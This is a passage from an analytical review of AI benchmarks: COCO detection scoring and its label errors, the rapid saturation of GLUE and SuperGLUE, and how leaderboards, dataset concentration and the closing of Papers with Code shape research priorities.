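But exact positions matter more in some uses than in others. Bolya and colleagues point out that a tumour detector must above all notice the tumour, since a doctor can correct the marked position by hand, while a robot that is slightly wrong about where a cup is may fail to pick it up. A buyer can't tell from a single AP figure which of these uses a detector suits. Bolya and colleagues' tool, TIDE, sorts mistakes into six types, such as a wrong category, a bad position or a missed object, and measures how much AP would rise if each type were fixed on its own.

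COCO's own analysis software fixed one type of error after another and measured the extra gain from each. Bolya and colleagues found that this exaggerated the importance of the errors fixed later. When they swapped two of the steps, false alarms on empty background, which had looked like a leading problem, looked much less important. Researchers who relied on the original charts could have chosen the wrong problem to work on.

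### Mask R-CNN, YOLO and DETR

COCO also supplied the training data needed for precise segmentation. Its 2014 release had 886,000 detailed outlines in its training and validation sets alone, compared with almost 7,000 in PASCAL VOC.

Mask R-CNN, from 2017, made good use of them. It finds boxes that probably contain an object, then names the object and adjusts the box, and finally decides which pixels in the box belong to the object. Two of its four authors, Piotr Dollár and Ross Girshick, had helped build COCO.

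Singh and colleagues put the relative gain in mask AP from Mask R-CNN to the best models of 2022 and 2023 at about 70%, but their own tests suggest a gain of about a third. The 50-layer detector above, which follows Mask R-CNN's design, has an AP of 37.1, and four high-performing recent detectors average 49.6. The 70% figure is presumably measured from an early, weaker version of Mask R-CNN.

The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors were designed for speed, so they skip the search for regions and predict all boxes in a single pass. They tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so most versions need a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. In *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors under identical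 conditions. YOLOv3, released in 2018, reached a COCO AP of 29.4, and YOLOX, released in 2021, reached 45.3.

DETR, from 2020, made the clean-up step unnecessary. It uses a transformer, a type of network first developed for language, and starts with a fixed number of slots called queries. Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, so the model learns not to report the same object twice. Early versions were accurate but slow. *RT-DETRv4* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that RT-DETR was the first DETR model to run in real time, and that it beat the YOLO models of its day on both speed and accuracy. The successor introduced in the paper reaches 49.8 AP at 273 images per second in its smallest size and 57.0 AP at 78 in its largest.

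COCO standardized how researchers measured accuracy, but not speed. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) found that developers of YOLO models often left the clean-up step out of their timings, and that an overheating graphics chip could distort the results. Some papers also measured speed on a compressed version of a model and accuracy on the full one. When Robinson and colleagues compressed D-FINE, another descendant of DETR, in the straightforward way, its AP fell from 55.1 to 0.5. A change to the conversion code brought it back to 55.0, but a user who relied on the published figures could have ended up with a far less accurate model than they expected.

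### Captions, keypoints and relabelled versions

The COCO team collected five written captions for each image, so researchers could also use the dataset to train and test systems that caption images. Another COCO task is keypoint detection, in which a system locates points on a person's body, such as elbows and knees. The 2014 release had nearly 270,000 outlined people, many of them partly hidden or in odd poses.

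Other groups have relabelled COCO's photographs. LVIS has 1,203 categories for them, including many rare ones. For Sama-COCO, annotators relabelled the photographs by hand using the original categories. COCO-O keeps those categories but uses new pictures, including sketches, cartoons and tattoos, to test whether a detector still works when the style changes.

### Errors in the outlines

A detector can reach the top thresholds only if the labels are as exact as the scoring, and many of COCO's labels are not. Singh and colleagues inspected thousands of masks and found several recurring faults. Workers drew outlines by clicking points around an object, which produced straight edges and coarse boundaries. The drawing tool couldn't cut holes, so the gap inside a cup's handle is labeled as part of the cup. Some outlines of a television include the figurines in front of it, while others go around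 them. Some bunches of bananas have a single label. In the validation set, 410 pairs of masks cover nearly the same area, often because one worker called an armchair a chair and another called it a couch.

Singh and colleagues corrected these faults in a new version, COCO-ReM. They redrew the masks with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation system, and added missing objects, mostly from LVIS. They then checked every redrawn validation mask by eye and redid about 900. The validation set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689.

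All fifty detectors scored higher on the corrected labels, although none had trained on them. The highest-scoring one gained 7.7 points. Scores at the 0.50 threshold hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain came from thresholds of 0.75 and above, where accurate outlines had been counted as wrong because they didn't match the inaccurate ones in COCO's original labels.

Some rankings changed too. On the original labels, ViTDet, which works by regions like Mask R-CNN, had outscored Mask2Former, which uses queries like DETR. On COCO-ReM the order reversed, and Mask2Former's outlines do look sharper. The reversal calls for some caution because SAM drew most of the new outlines, and its style may suit some detectors better than others. But the SAM team had already reported that people preferred SAM's masks to ViTDet's even though ViTDet scored higher on COCO, so scoring against the original labels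 probably did favor the wrong model.

Detectors also learn COCO's mistakes. Singh and colleagues found that the four strong detectors they examined most closely did worse on the corrected labels in 11 of the 80 categories, including scissors and dining tables. The detectors' masks covered the holes in scissor handles, as did the masks they were trained on.

Kim and colleagues found the same kind of effect with bounding boxes. They used software to correct COCO's training labels, producing MJ-COCO, which has 49,705 labelled bananas where COCO has 9,458. They trained five detectors on each version. With the new labels, all five did worse on COCO's validation set, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, but better on Sama-COCO and on Objects365, a separate dataset. Results on PASCAL VOC were mixed. The differences are small, and the automatic correction surely adds some errors. Still, part of a COCO score appears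 to come from imitating the way COCO was labelled.

Estimates of how many images have errors vary widely. Kim and colleagues had an expert look for images with any fault, and their counts imply that about 35% of 117,267 training images have one. Their reported figure of 44.9% also includes images that their software flagged by mistake. An earlier study they cite used an automatic method called ObjectLab and found missing objects in about 5% of images, badly placed boxes in 3% and wrong categories in 0.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from how bad a box has to be to count as an error.

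### Are detectors over-tuned to COCO?

Robinson and colleagues reported an AP of 60.1 for the largest model in their RF-DETR family, at 17 milliseconds per image, and they believe it is the first real-time detector to pass 60. They also argued that other specialist detectors, which are trained for a fixed list of categories, are over-tuned to COCO because their training schedules and settings suit its particular mix of images.

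The way researchers use COCO makes this plausible. The test labels are hidden, but papers commonly report scores on the public validation set, which teams also use to choose their settings. Robinson and colleagues say that D-FINE's developers tried many settings on that set and reported the best. RF-DETR's COCO scores also come from the validation set.

To test the claim, they used RF100-VL, a group of 100 varied datasets, and trained each detector on each one. These are the results for medium-sized models:

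| Detector | COCO AP | RF100-VL AP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| YOLOv11 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| RT-DETR | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| LW-DETR | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| D-FINE | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RF-DETR | 54.7 | 61.7 |

The order is almost the same in both columns. Only D-FINE and RF-DETR, which were 0.3 points apart on COCO, change places. A researcher who picked a detector by its COCO score would have done well on the other datasets.

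The sizes of the gains carry over much less well. D-FINE, which is built on RT-DETR, beats it by 6.0 points on COCO but by only 1.0 on RF100-VL. RT-DETR's lead over YOLOv8 grows from 1.7 points to 3.1, so D-FINE's lead didn't shrink simply because all differences are smaller on RF100-VL. Over-tuning is a reasonable explanation. D-FINE's overall AP on RF100-VL is still higher than RT-DETR's, so Robinson and colleagues overstate the case when they write that D-FINE does worse. It trails by 0.2 points at the 0.50 threshold and by 0.4 on small objects.

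They also have an interest in the answer. Three of the five authors work for Roboflow, which both the detector and the collection are named after, and one of them is first author of the paper that introduced RF100-VL. Their own smallest model shows the pattern they criticise in others. It beats the smallest D-FINE by 5.3 points on COCO but scores 57.8 on RF100-VL, compared with D-FINE's 58.2. With extra training on each dataset, their model scores 58.6.

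RF-DETR's advantage may come more from its training data than from avoiding COCO-specific tricks. Its main novelty is a method for training thousands of network designs at once and choosing among them afterwards. In a step-by-step comparison, a better pretrained network and more pretraining raised COCO AP from 51.6 to 54.3, and this method added 0.3.

Evidence from outside Roboflow also shows how little a COCO score can reveal about unfamiliar images. In *RT-DETR-World*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list published results for two detectors that score almost the same on COCO, YOLO-World at 46.0 and OV-DEIM at 45.9. On COCO-O, which contains sketches, cartoons and other unusual pictures, YOLO-World scores 27.3 and OV-DEIM 43.3, a gap of 16 points. Neither had trained on COCO's images, so over-tuning in training can't explain the gap, but the two detectors are built on different underlying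 networks.

### COCO in 2026

Researchers still use COCO, but some now use it alongside broader tests. RT-DETR-World is an open-vocabulary detector, so a user can type in the names of the objects to look for, including ones it never saw in training. COCO's 80 categories can't test that ability properly, so Zhang and colleagues use LVIS as a main test and report COCO as a reference point for familiar kinds of image. The largest version of their detector scores 47.2 on COCO and 46.2 on COCO-O. Its training data also includes COCO's photographs, and because LVIS is a relabelling of COCO, the team had to remove every test image from that data.

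## Why did GLUE shape language research so quickly and run out so soon?

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine English-language tasks with one overall score. A group based mainly at New York University and the University of Washington released it in April 2018. By July 2019 the best system had outscored the human baseline, and the organisers had built a harder successor, SuperGLUE, whose human baseline was not beaten until January 2021. Over the same period, most language researchers adopted the approach of pretraining a large network on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning it on each task.

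### Nine tasks and one average

Most language systems in 2018 handled one task and struggled with other kinds of text. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tasks, mostly from existing datasets, to reward systems that could handle many.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,100 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 |
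| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 108,000 | 11,000 |
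| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | The same, where the answer depends on what a pronoun refers to | 634 | 146 |

In one RTE example, the first sentence reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The second is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The right answer is no because the first sentence doesn't imply the second, even though the second is true.

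WNLI items start from a text with an ambiguous pronoun. Suppose someone mentions putting a cake in the refrigerator and adds, "It has a lot of butter in it." The GLUE team replaced the pronoun with each noun it could refer to. A system has to accept "The cake has a lot of butter in it" and reject the same claim about the refrigerator. Both versions are grammatical, so the system can't use grammar to choose between them.

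The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores $s_k$, each out of 100:

$$\text{GLUE score}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}s_k$$

The GLUE score weights every task equally, however many test items the task has. A system that gets 13 more of WNLI's 146 items right gains 8.9 points on that task and about one point on the GLUE score. On QQP, 3,900 more correct answers add one point of accuracy but only about 0.1 points to the GLUE score, so one WNLI answer affects the score as much as roughly 2,700 QQP answers.

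Small tasks also add noise. At 65% accuracy, WNLI's standard error is 3.9 points, or 0.4 points on the overall score. The organisers kept equal weights in SuperGLUE because they had no fair way to decide which tasks mattered more. That is reasonable, but equal weighting let 146 sentence pairs taken from fiction strongly affect which system ranked first.

### Open rules and small training sets

GLUE accepted any system that could take one or two sentences and return an answer. SentEval, an earlier collection of language tasks, accepted only systems that turn each sentence separately into a list of numbers for a simple classifier to use. This ruled out some of the best methods. On SNLI, an inference dataset much like MNLI, the best system that encoded each sentence separately had 86.3% accuracy in April 2018, while the best one that compared the words of the two sentences directly had 89.3%.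 BERT, which came out six months later, processes both sentences together, so SentEval could not have measured its full ability.

Like ImageNet's organisers, the GLUE team kept the test labels hidden. They allowed two submissions a day.

Five of GLUE's nine tasks have fewer than 9,000 training examples, and because all tasks are weighted equally, those five make up more than half of the score. One of them, RTE, has about 2,500 training pairs of sentences, too few for a network that starts from random weights to learn much English. When GLUE opened, systems scored around 56% on RTE, where guessing gets about half the answers right.

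The GLUE team included small tasks deliberately, so that systems would have to carry knowledge over from one task to another. They expected a single network trained on all nine tasks to have the advantage. The most useful knowledge turned out to come from ordinary text with no labels at all:

- ELMo, from early 2018, used two networks that learned to predict words, one reading forwards and one backwards. Researchers fed its representations of words into a separate network for each task.
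- OpenAI's GPT, from June 2018, learned to predict the next word. Its developers then fine-tuned the whole network on each task.
- Google's BERT, from October 2018, learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Its developers also fine-tuned a separate copy for each task.

An experiment with BERT gives a good idea of how much pretraining helped. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned BERT on different amounts of GLUE's training data. It scored 80.5 with all the data, 75.8 with up to 5,000 examples per task, and 68.5 with no more than 500. Nangia and Bowman stress how far BERT falls when data are scarce, but 68.5 was still about the same as the score of GLUE's original baselines, which had used all the training data, up to 393,000 examples per task.

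### From 66.5 to 88.4 in fifteen months

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Baseline built on ELMo | 66.5 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.2 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, a Microsoft system built on BERT | 83.9 |
| July 2019 | XLNet, Carnegie Mellon and Google | 88.4 |
| | Human baseline | 87.1 |

Most of these figures come from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Nangia and Bowman supply the MT-DNN score and put GLUE's starting point at 70.0 instead of 66.5. Both starting points are correct. The GLUE team had trained the same ELMo-based design in two ways. Nine separate networks, one per task, averaged 66.5, and one network that shared most of its weights across all nine tasks averaged 70.0. (An early version of the GLUE paper has 69.0 for the shared network.)

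The choice of baseline matters most for GPT, which improved on the lower one (66.5) by 6.3 points and on the higher one (70.0) by 2.8. The lower baseline is the closer comparison of methods because GPT's developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, but the higher one was the score to beat.

GLUE made the advantage of pretraining easy to see. A team with a new pretrained model could show in one row of a table that the model beat earlier systems on grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and inference, as the GPT and BERT teams did. Before GLUE, they would have had to pick their own tasks, and a sceptical reader could have wondered about the ones they left out. ELMo had already used pretraining before GLUE, and the SuperGLUE team attributed the gains to bigger networks, more computing power and more text, as well as to better designs.

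ImageNet had provided both a contest and the million labelled images that made the winning method possible. GLUE provided little data from which a network could learn English, so it influenced research mostly through its choice of tasks and its scoring.

### The 37 answers that beat the human score

For about a year, no system on the leaderboard scored above 65.1% on WNLI, which a system can get by ignoring the sentences and always answering "doesn't follow". Many teams submitted that answer for every item. Some papers suggested that the task was broken, and BERT's developers called it "problematic".

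They had some reason to, because many sentences in WNLI's training set reappear in its development set (the labelled examples that teams use for tuning) with a different second sentence and the opposite label. A network that memorised the training set could therefore do far worse than chance, and one of the GLUE team's own networks got only 9.9% of the development set right. But people scored 95.9% on the test, so the test was sound.

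In the first half of 2019, researchers made up for the shortage of data by automatically generating many extra pronoun examples. WNLI accuracy rose to 90.4%, a gain of 37 correct answers out of 146, which added 2.8 points to the GLUE score. XLNet's July score included this gain. With the old WNLI score, it would have averaged 85.6, below the human baseline of 87.1.

XLNet was still much better than the systems of 2018, but when a machine first "beat humans" at GLUE depended on one small task and a method made specifically for it.

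### How Nangia and Bowman measured people

GLUE opened without a human score for its main tasks, so for the first year nobody knew how far models were from human performance. Nangia and Bowman measured human performance in the spring of 2019. They hired online workers with no special expertise and gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Workers who got at least 65% of the practice examples right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task (145 for WNLI), and Nangia and Bowman used the majority label as the human answer.

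"Human vs. Muppet" calls its human score of 87.1 on GLUE a conservative estimate because the workers who took the test had so little preparation. On CoLA, the grammar task, they scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. BERT, by contrast, had 8,500 training examples for that task.

The Quora questions caused the most trouble. Workers got 80.4% of them right, and BERT got 89.3%. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the guidelines Quora's labellers had used, and found it hard to write instructions that matched the labels. BERT could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 examples. The human score on this task seems to reflect how well people guess an unstated rule more than how well they understand questions.

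MT-DNN's advantage over people on QQP alone added 1.2 points to its GLUE score. If people had matched it on that task, their average would have been about 88.3, level with XLNet's.

Nangia and Bowman also compared people and BERT on only the items where all five workers agreed. People averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This supports the idea that unclear instructions had lowered human scores, but selecting items on which people agree also raises those scores, so 93.7 probably overestimates human performance on the whole test.

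However, the human estimate of 87.1 may well be higher than a typical worker would score alone, because a majority vote of five usually does better than one person. XLNet's lead of 1.3 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the human figure, since a sample of 500 items gives a standard error of about 1.5 points on a typical task. By mid-2019, then, the best systems and briefly trained workers seem to have scored about the same on GLUE.

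### The diagnostic set

The GLUE team expected that systems might find superficial ways to do well, so they wrote a separate set of sentence pairs by hand and tagged each pair with the kind of knowledge it required, such as word meaning, sentence structure, logic or common sense. One pair consists of "Cape sparrows eat seeds, along with soft plant parts and insects" and a version in which the seeds eat the sparrows. Another consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird".

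Every system on the leaderboard had to answer these questions using its network trained for MNLI, but the results didn't count towards the GLUE score. The team scored the answers by their correlation with the right ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Expert human annotators averaged 0.80. The best baseline in 2018 reached 0.28. In July 2019, when the top GLUE score had passed the human baseline, the best systems were at 0.42.

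Systems got much better at some constructions, such as double negatives, but stayed near or below chance on others. In most sentences a specific word implies a general one, so anyone who owns a Tesla owns a car. Negation reverses this, so anyone who has never owned a car has never owned a Tesla. Some of the 2018 baselines had learned to treat swapping "car" and "Tesla" as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, but applied the rule in the wrong direction after a negation. Systems still got this kind of sentence wrong a year later.

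The diagnostic set contains far more awkward sentences than ordinary text does, so a score of 0.42 doesn't mean that a system misunderstood most of what it read. The human score came from experts, but their expertise can't explain much of the gap, because ordinary online workers scored 0.77 on a slightly simplified version of the same questions. The GLUE score and the diagnostic set supported very different conclusions about whether machines understood English as well as people, and the leaderboard ranked systems by the GLUE score alone.

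### Shortcuts in the training data

Part of the explanation is how people wrote the sentences. For MNLI and SNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it, and one that did neither. People in a hurry fall into habits, and the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to add a word like "not", "nobody" or "never".

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how much these habits revealed about the correct answers by training a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The question makes no sense without the first sentence, and guessing among the three answers gets about a third right, but the classifier got 67% on SNLI and 53% on MNLI. It had learned, among other things, that negative words usually go with contradictions.

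The GLUE team also tested their diagnostic set with classifiers that saw only the second sentence, and these did about as well as chance. A system therefore couldn't do well on the set by relying on cues in the second sentence alone.

A system that reads both sentences can still use other shortcuts. The early version of the GLUE paper reports that one baseline answered "follows" for 65% of the diagnostic pairs, when that was the correct answer for only 42%. The GLUE team suspected that the baseline had learned to answer "follows" whenever the two sentences shared most of their words.

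*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested this suspicion with thousands of generated sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In half of the pairs, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, as with "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, was almost always right when the second sentence followed. When it didn't, BERT was right less than a fifth of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

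BERT's MNLI accuracy was about 86%, so the shortcut must work well on MNLI. When McCoy and colleagues added pairs like theirs to the training data, BERT mostly stopped making the mistake. BERT could learn the difference, but MNLI's training data had too few counterexamples for it to do so, and the test set had too few to noticeably lower the score of a system that hadn't learned it.

These studies concern inference data, so they don't show that every GLUE gain came from shortcuts. The grammar task, for example, uses sentences from linguistics books and articles, and scores on it rose from 35.0 for an ELMo baseline to 60.5 for BERT. But MNLI was one of GLUE's largest tasks, and several teams used it as extra training data for other tasks, so its weaknesses could easily spread to them.

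### SuperGLUE

The organisers began work on a replacement before any system had passed the human baseline. They asked other researchers to propose tasks and got about 30 suggestions. A task had to test understanding of English, have an automatic scoring method that agreed with human judgement, and come with public training data that others could legally reuse. Most college-educated English speakers also had to be able to do it without specialist knowledge, which ruled out tasks based on medical notes.

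A task also had to be too hard for existing systems. The team tested BERT and a group of online workers on the candidate tasks and dropped those on which the workers did little or no better than BERT. They rejected PAWS, which asks whether two very similar sentences mean the same thing, because BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%.

Eight tasks remained. Two of them, RTE and a repaired version of the pronoun task, came from GLUE. The others had more varied formats, including questions about whole paragraphs. In COPA, for example, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. Most of the tasks had little training data, with 400 examples for COPA and 250 for another task, CommitmentBank.

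This time the organisers had human scores from the start. They took four of these scores from earlier studies and collected the rest with a method like Nangia and Bowman's, using 100 test items for most tasks. People averaged 89.8, and the best BERT baseline averaged 71.5. The team thought the gap would be hard to close. They also tightened the submission limit to six a month.

The slides for *DeBERTa* give some of the SuperGLUE scores that followed. Facebook's RoBERTa, made mainly by training BERT's design for longer on more text, reached 84.6, and Google's T5, with 11 billion weights, reached 89.3. Google then combined T5 with its Meena model and scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, as Endicott reported in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. Microsoft's DeBERTa took first place a day later. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports a score of 90.3 for the winning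 entry, a combination of several models, and 89.9 for a single model with 1.5 billion weights.

DeBERTa's lead over people on SuperGLUE was again too small to mean much. Human accuracy on the benchmark's yes-or-no questions was 89%, a figure with a standard error of about 3 points when measured on 100 items. Microsoft didn't claim that DeBERTa understood language as people do. Endicott quotes the company's remark that people are extremely good at solving a new task with little or no demonstration.

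SuperGLUE lasted less than two years partly because its organisers selected tasks that BERT failed. This guaranteed room for improvement over BERT, but not over a model with the same basic design and far more training. Many of the tasks were hard for BERT because they had few training examples, and better pretraining was already reducing the need for such examples, so one improvement could raise most of the eight scores at once. GLUE had run out for much the same reason. In practice, many of its nine tasks measured the same thing, which was how much English a system knew before it saw any training examples.

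Stanford University's annual AI Index report (2021) cited the two benchmarks as evidence that language systems were improving faster than the tests for them. Developers of large general-purpose models have since moved to broader tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

### GLUE's tasks in 2025 and 2026

GLUE is still useful for small models. Search engines, spam filters and document classifiers don't need a system that can write text, and a BERT-style network, known as an encoder, does this work quickly and with little computing power. Developers of new encoders such as ModernBERT, from December 2024, and NeoBERT, from 2025, still report results on GLUE's tasks, usually leaving out WNLI, because this is the easiest way to compare a new model with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

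The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, uses tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence, or on only 10 million in one track. The organisers measure how well the model performs the tasks after fine-tuning and test its knowledge of grammar. Models trained on so little text still score well below the ceiling, so researchers can still use the tasks to compare them.

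## How do leaderboards decide what researchers work on?

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations and found that all of them used GLUE, although no rule required it. Leaderboards have this influence because a project built around a popular benchmark usually takes fewer resources than the alternatives and is easier to publish.

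### Why researchers choose the popular benchmark

A shared score lets people who have never met build on each other's work. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remembered a field so small that everyone at a conference knew everyone else. They judged a system by whether it did something no machine had done before. When the field expanded in the late 1990s and early 2000s, they could no longer keep track of such achievements through friends and colleagues. With a benchmark, anyone can download the leading system's code, change one part and see whether the score goes up.

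A record score also helps a paper through peer review. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, describes how a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to get into a leading conference, though it was rarely enough by itself. Dehghani and colleagues say that reviewers often object when a method hasn't been tested on some well-known dataset or doesn't have the best score there, and may do so even if the dataset is a poor fit. This is hardest on new methods, which can easily start several points behind one that others have tuned for years.

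Using a popular benchmark also takes less work than building a new one. Labeling MS COCO took over 70,000 hours, and new users get the labels free. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular benchmarks also come with software that runs and scores a new method with very little effort. A team that wants more suitable data has to collect it and then rerun older methods on it, because nobody has published scores to compare with. The leading methods become easier to extend too. Dehghani and colleagues note that most follow-ups to the Vision Transformer, an influential image model, start from the weights its developers released.

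Funders and companies read leaderboards too. In DARPA's early speech contests, the team with the best score got the grant. NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on FERET, a face recognition contest, because the US Department of Defense wanted more research on that technology. Companies have since come to spend more than the government. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, and spending by Google, Microsoft and Meta at $20 billion or more.

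Companies also advertise their scores. Raji and colleagues quote Microsoft's claim that DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE was "an important milestone toward general AI". Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes technology executives reciting their company's MMLU score to shareholders. Researchers at these companies have good reason to work on whatever raises the score.

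### How few datasets carry the research

Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. Their data came from Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code, datasets and scores. In June 2021 they downloaded its records and grouped the papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, dataset *i* has $x_i$ uses and the average is $\bar{x}$, then

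$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60. Five datasets would have the same Gini if they shared 100 uses as 57, 20, 12, 8 and 3. For comparison, the Gini for income is about 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures.

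After allowing for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that the Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the imaginary example, that is roughly the difference between a top dataset with 46 uses and one with 57. The trend was weaker in language research, and under some versions of the statistical model it wasn't clearly upward.

The Gini can also rise when new datasets attract few users. If five new datasets appear in the example and each is used once, the Gini rises from 0.60 to 0.76, even though nobody has switched to the most popular dataset. The team's model didn't adjust for the number of datasets, so part of the rise may come from a growing number of rarely used datasets.

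The figures for where datasets come from don't have this problem. More than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that the team could trace were of datasets from twelve institutions. In the median computer vision task, about 72% of the papers that used a dataset borrowed one made for another task, compared with about 27% in the median language task. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data collected for that purpose. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were purpose-made, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones.

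Koch and colleagues accept that some of this is healthy. A benchmark is only useful for comparison if many people use it, and few institutions have access to medical records or can afford to label a million images. But they worry that the institutions that supply the data also choose the problems. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight most used datasets. Those four accounted for about a third of all uses, and one of them, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn after a privacy controversy. The study didn't test whether funders had changed what researchers worked on, though the FERET contest suggests that they can.

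*LAND* (2026) provides more recent but narrower evidence, from datasets in neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way nerve cells signal to each other. Researchers there cite about 14 datasets for each new one released, so reuse is common. But a few popular datasets could account for much of that reuse, and *LAND* warns that the field is less healthy than it looks from the ratio.

### The closing of Papers with Code

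The study by Koch and colleagues is now harder to repeat because Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. According to Coursera, the site had more than 1,500 leaderboards at one count, and its old data are still public. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that the site's address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. CodeSOTA wants to replace Papers with Code, so it has an interest in stressing the loss, but the loss is real. Anyone could once look up the best published method for a task, with its code, on one page. Now a newcomer has to piece the ranking together from papers whose authors chose which rivals to include.

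Papers with Code was also useful for studying the field. *CoCon* (2023), a dataset that tracks how researchers combine methods and datasets, took its records from the site because the main alternatives were either much smaller or had been built from it. The archive can support similar studies of the field up to 2025, but not after.

A partial replacement for Papers with Code arrived in May 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a new version that Niels built while working at Hugging Face. AI agents read the papers and assemble the leaderboards, and Niels wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was checking the results himself for the time being. The new site needs far less labour than the original, which got much of its data from volunteers, but one person can't check much of what the whole field publishes.

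### From many methods to one

Leaderboards may also narrow the choice of methods. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of machine learning methods were competitive and had different strengths. Decision trees, for example, were easy to explain, and support vector machines had mathematical guarantees. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms linked to five such approaches. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The number on each of the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share fell steeply because the field was growing fast.

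Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop, and partly blame benchmarks for it. If a paper needs record accuracy, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best system. A scientist at Apple told them that gains from more data and computing power might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed". Intellectual breakthroughs are much harder to schedule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, repeats their point that accuracy tests suit deep learning especially well because larger networks reliably score higher.

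The format of published results changed too. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned quickly from little data looked good on such a plot even if its final accuracy wasn't the highest. Tables that list only final accuracy have largely replaced these curves, so a method now gets no credit for needing less data.

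The counts leave little doubt that methods narrowed, but they don't show that benchmarks caused it. AlexNet won by ten points in 2012, and many researchers would surely have switched to neural networks on learning that they worked so well. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the older methods couldn't make equal use of graphics chips and large datasets. Deep learning has also spread well beyond computer science. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that work using it has grown faster than total output in four broad domains of science since 2015, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or lost ground. Most of those scientists presumably don't care about leaderboard rankings and may just have found a tool that predicts better, although Koch and Peterson would say that the monoculture is spreading.

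### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method's success depends partly on which tasks the community happened to adopt, and they call this the benchmark lottery. One of their examples is Long Range Arena, which compares eleven transformers designed for very long inputs. They recalculated the ranking with different tasks included. The letters stand for models:

| Tasks counted | First place |
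|---|---|
| Full benchmark | B |
| Classifying long texts | L |
| Matching documents | S |
| ListOps, nested operations on lists of numbers | R |
| Classifying images read pixel by pixel | S |
| Tracing paths in an image | P |
| All of these except path tracing | T |
| All of these except ListOps | S |

Model B wins the full benchmark without winning any single task. It is in the top three on only one task, document matching, where it comes second. It presumably won because it had no very bad result to pull down its average. If the organisers had left out path tracing, B would have lost to T, and researchers might have spent the next year improving T instead.

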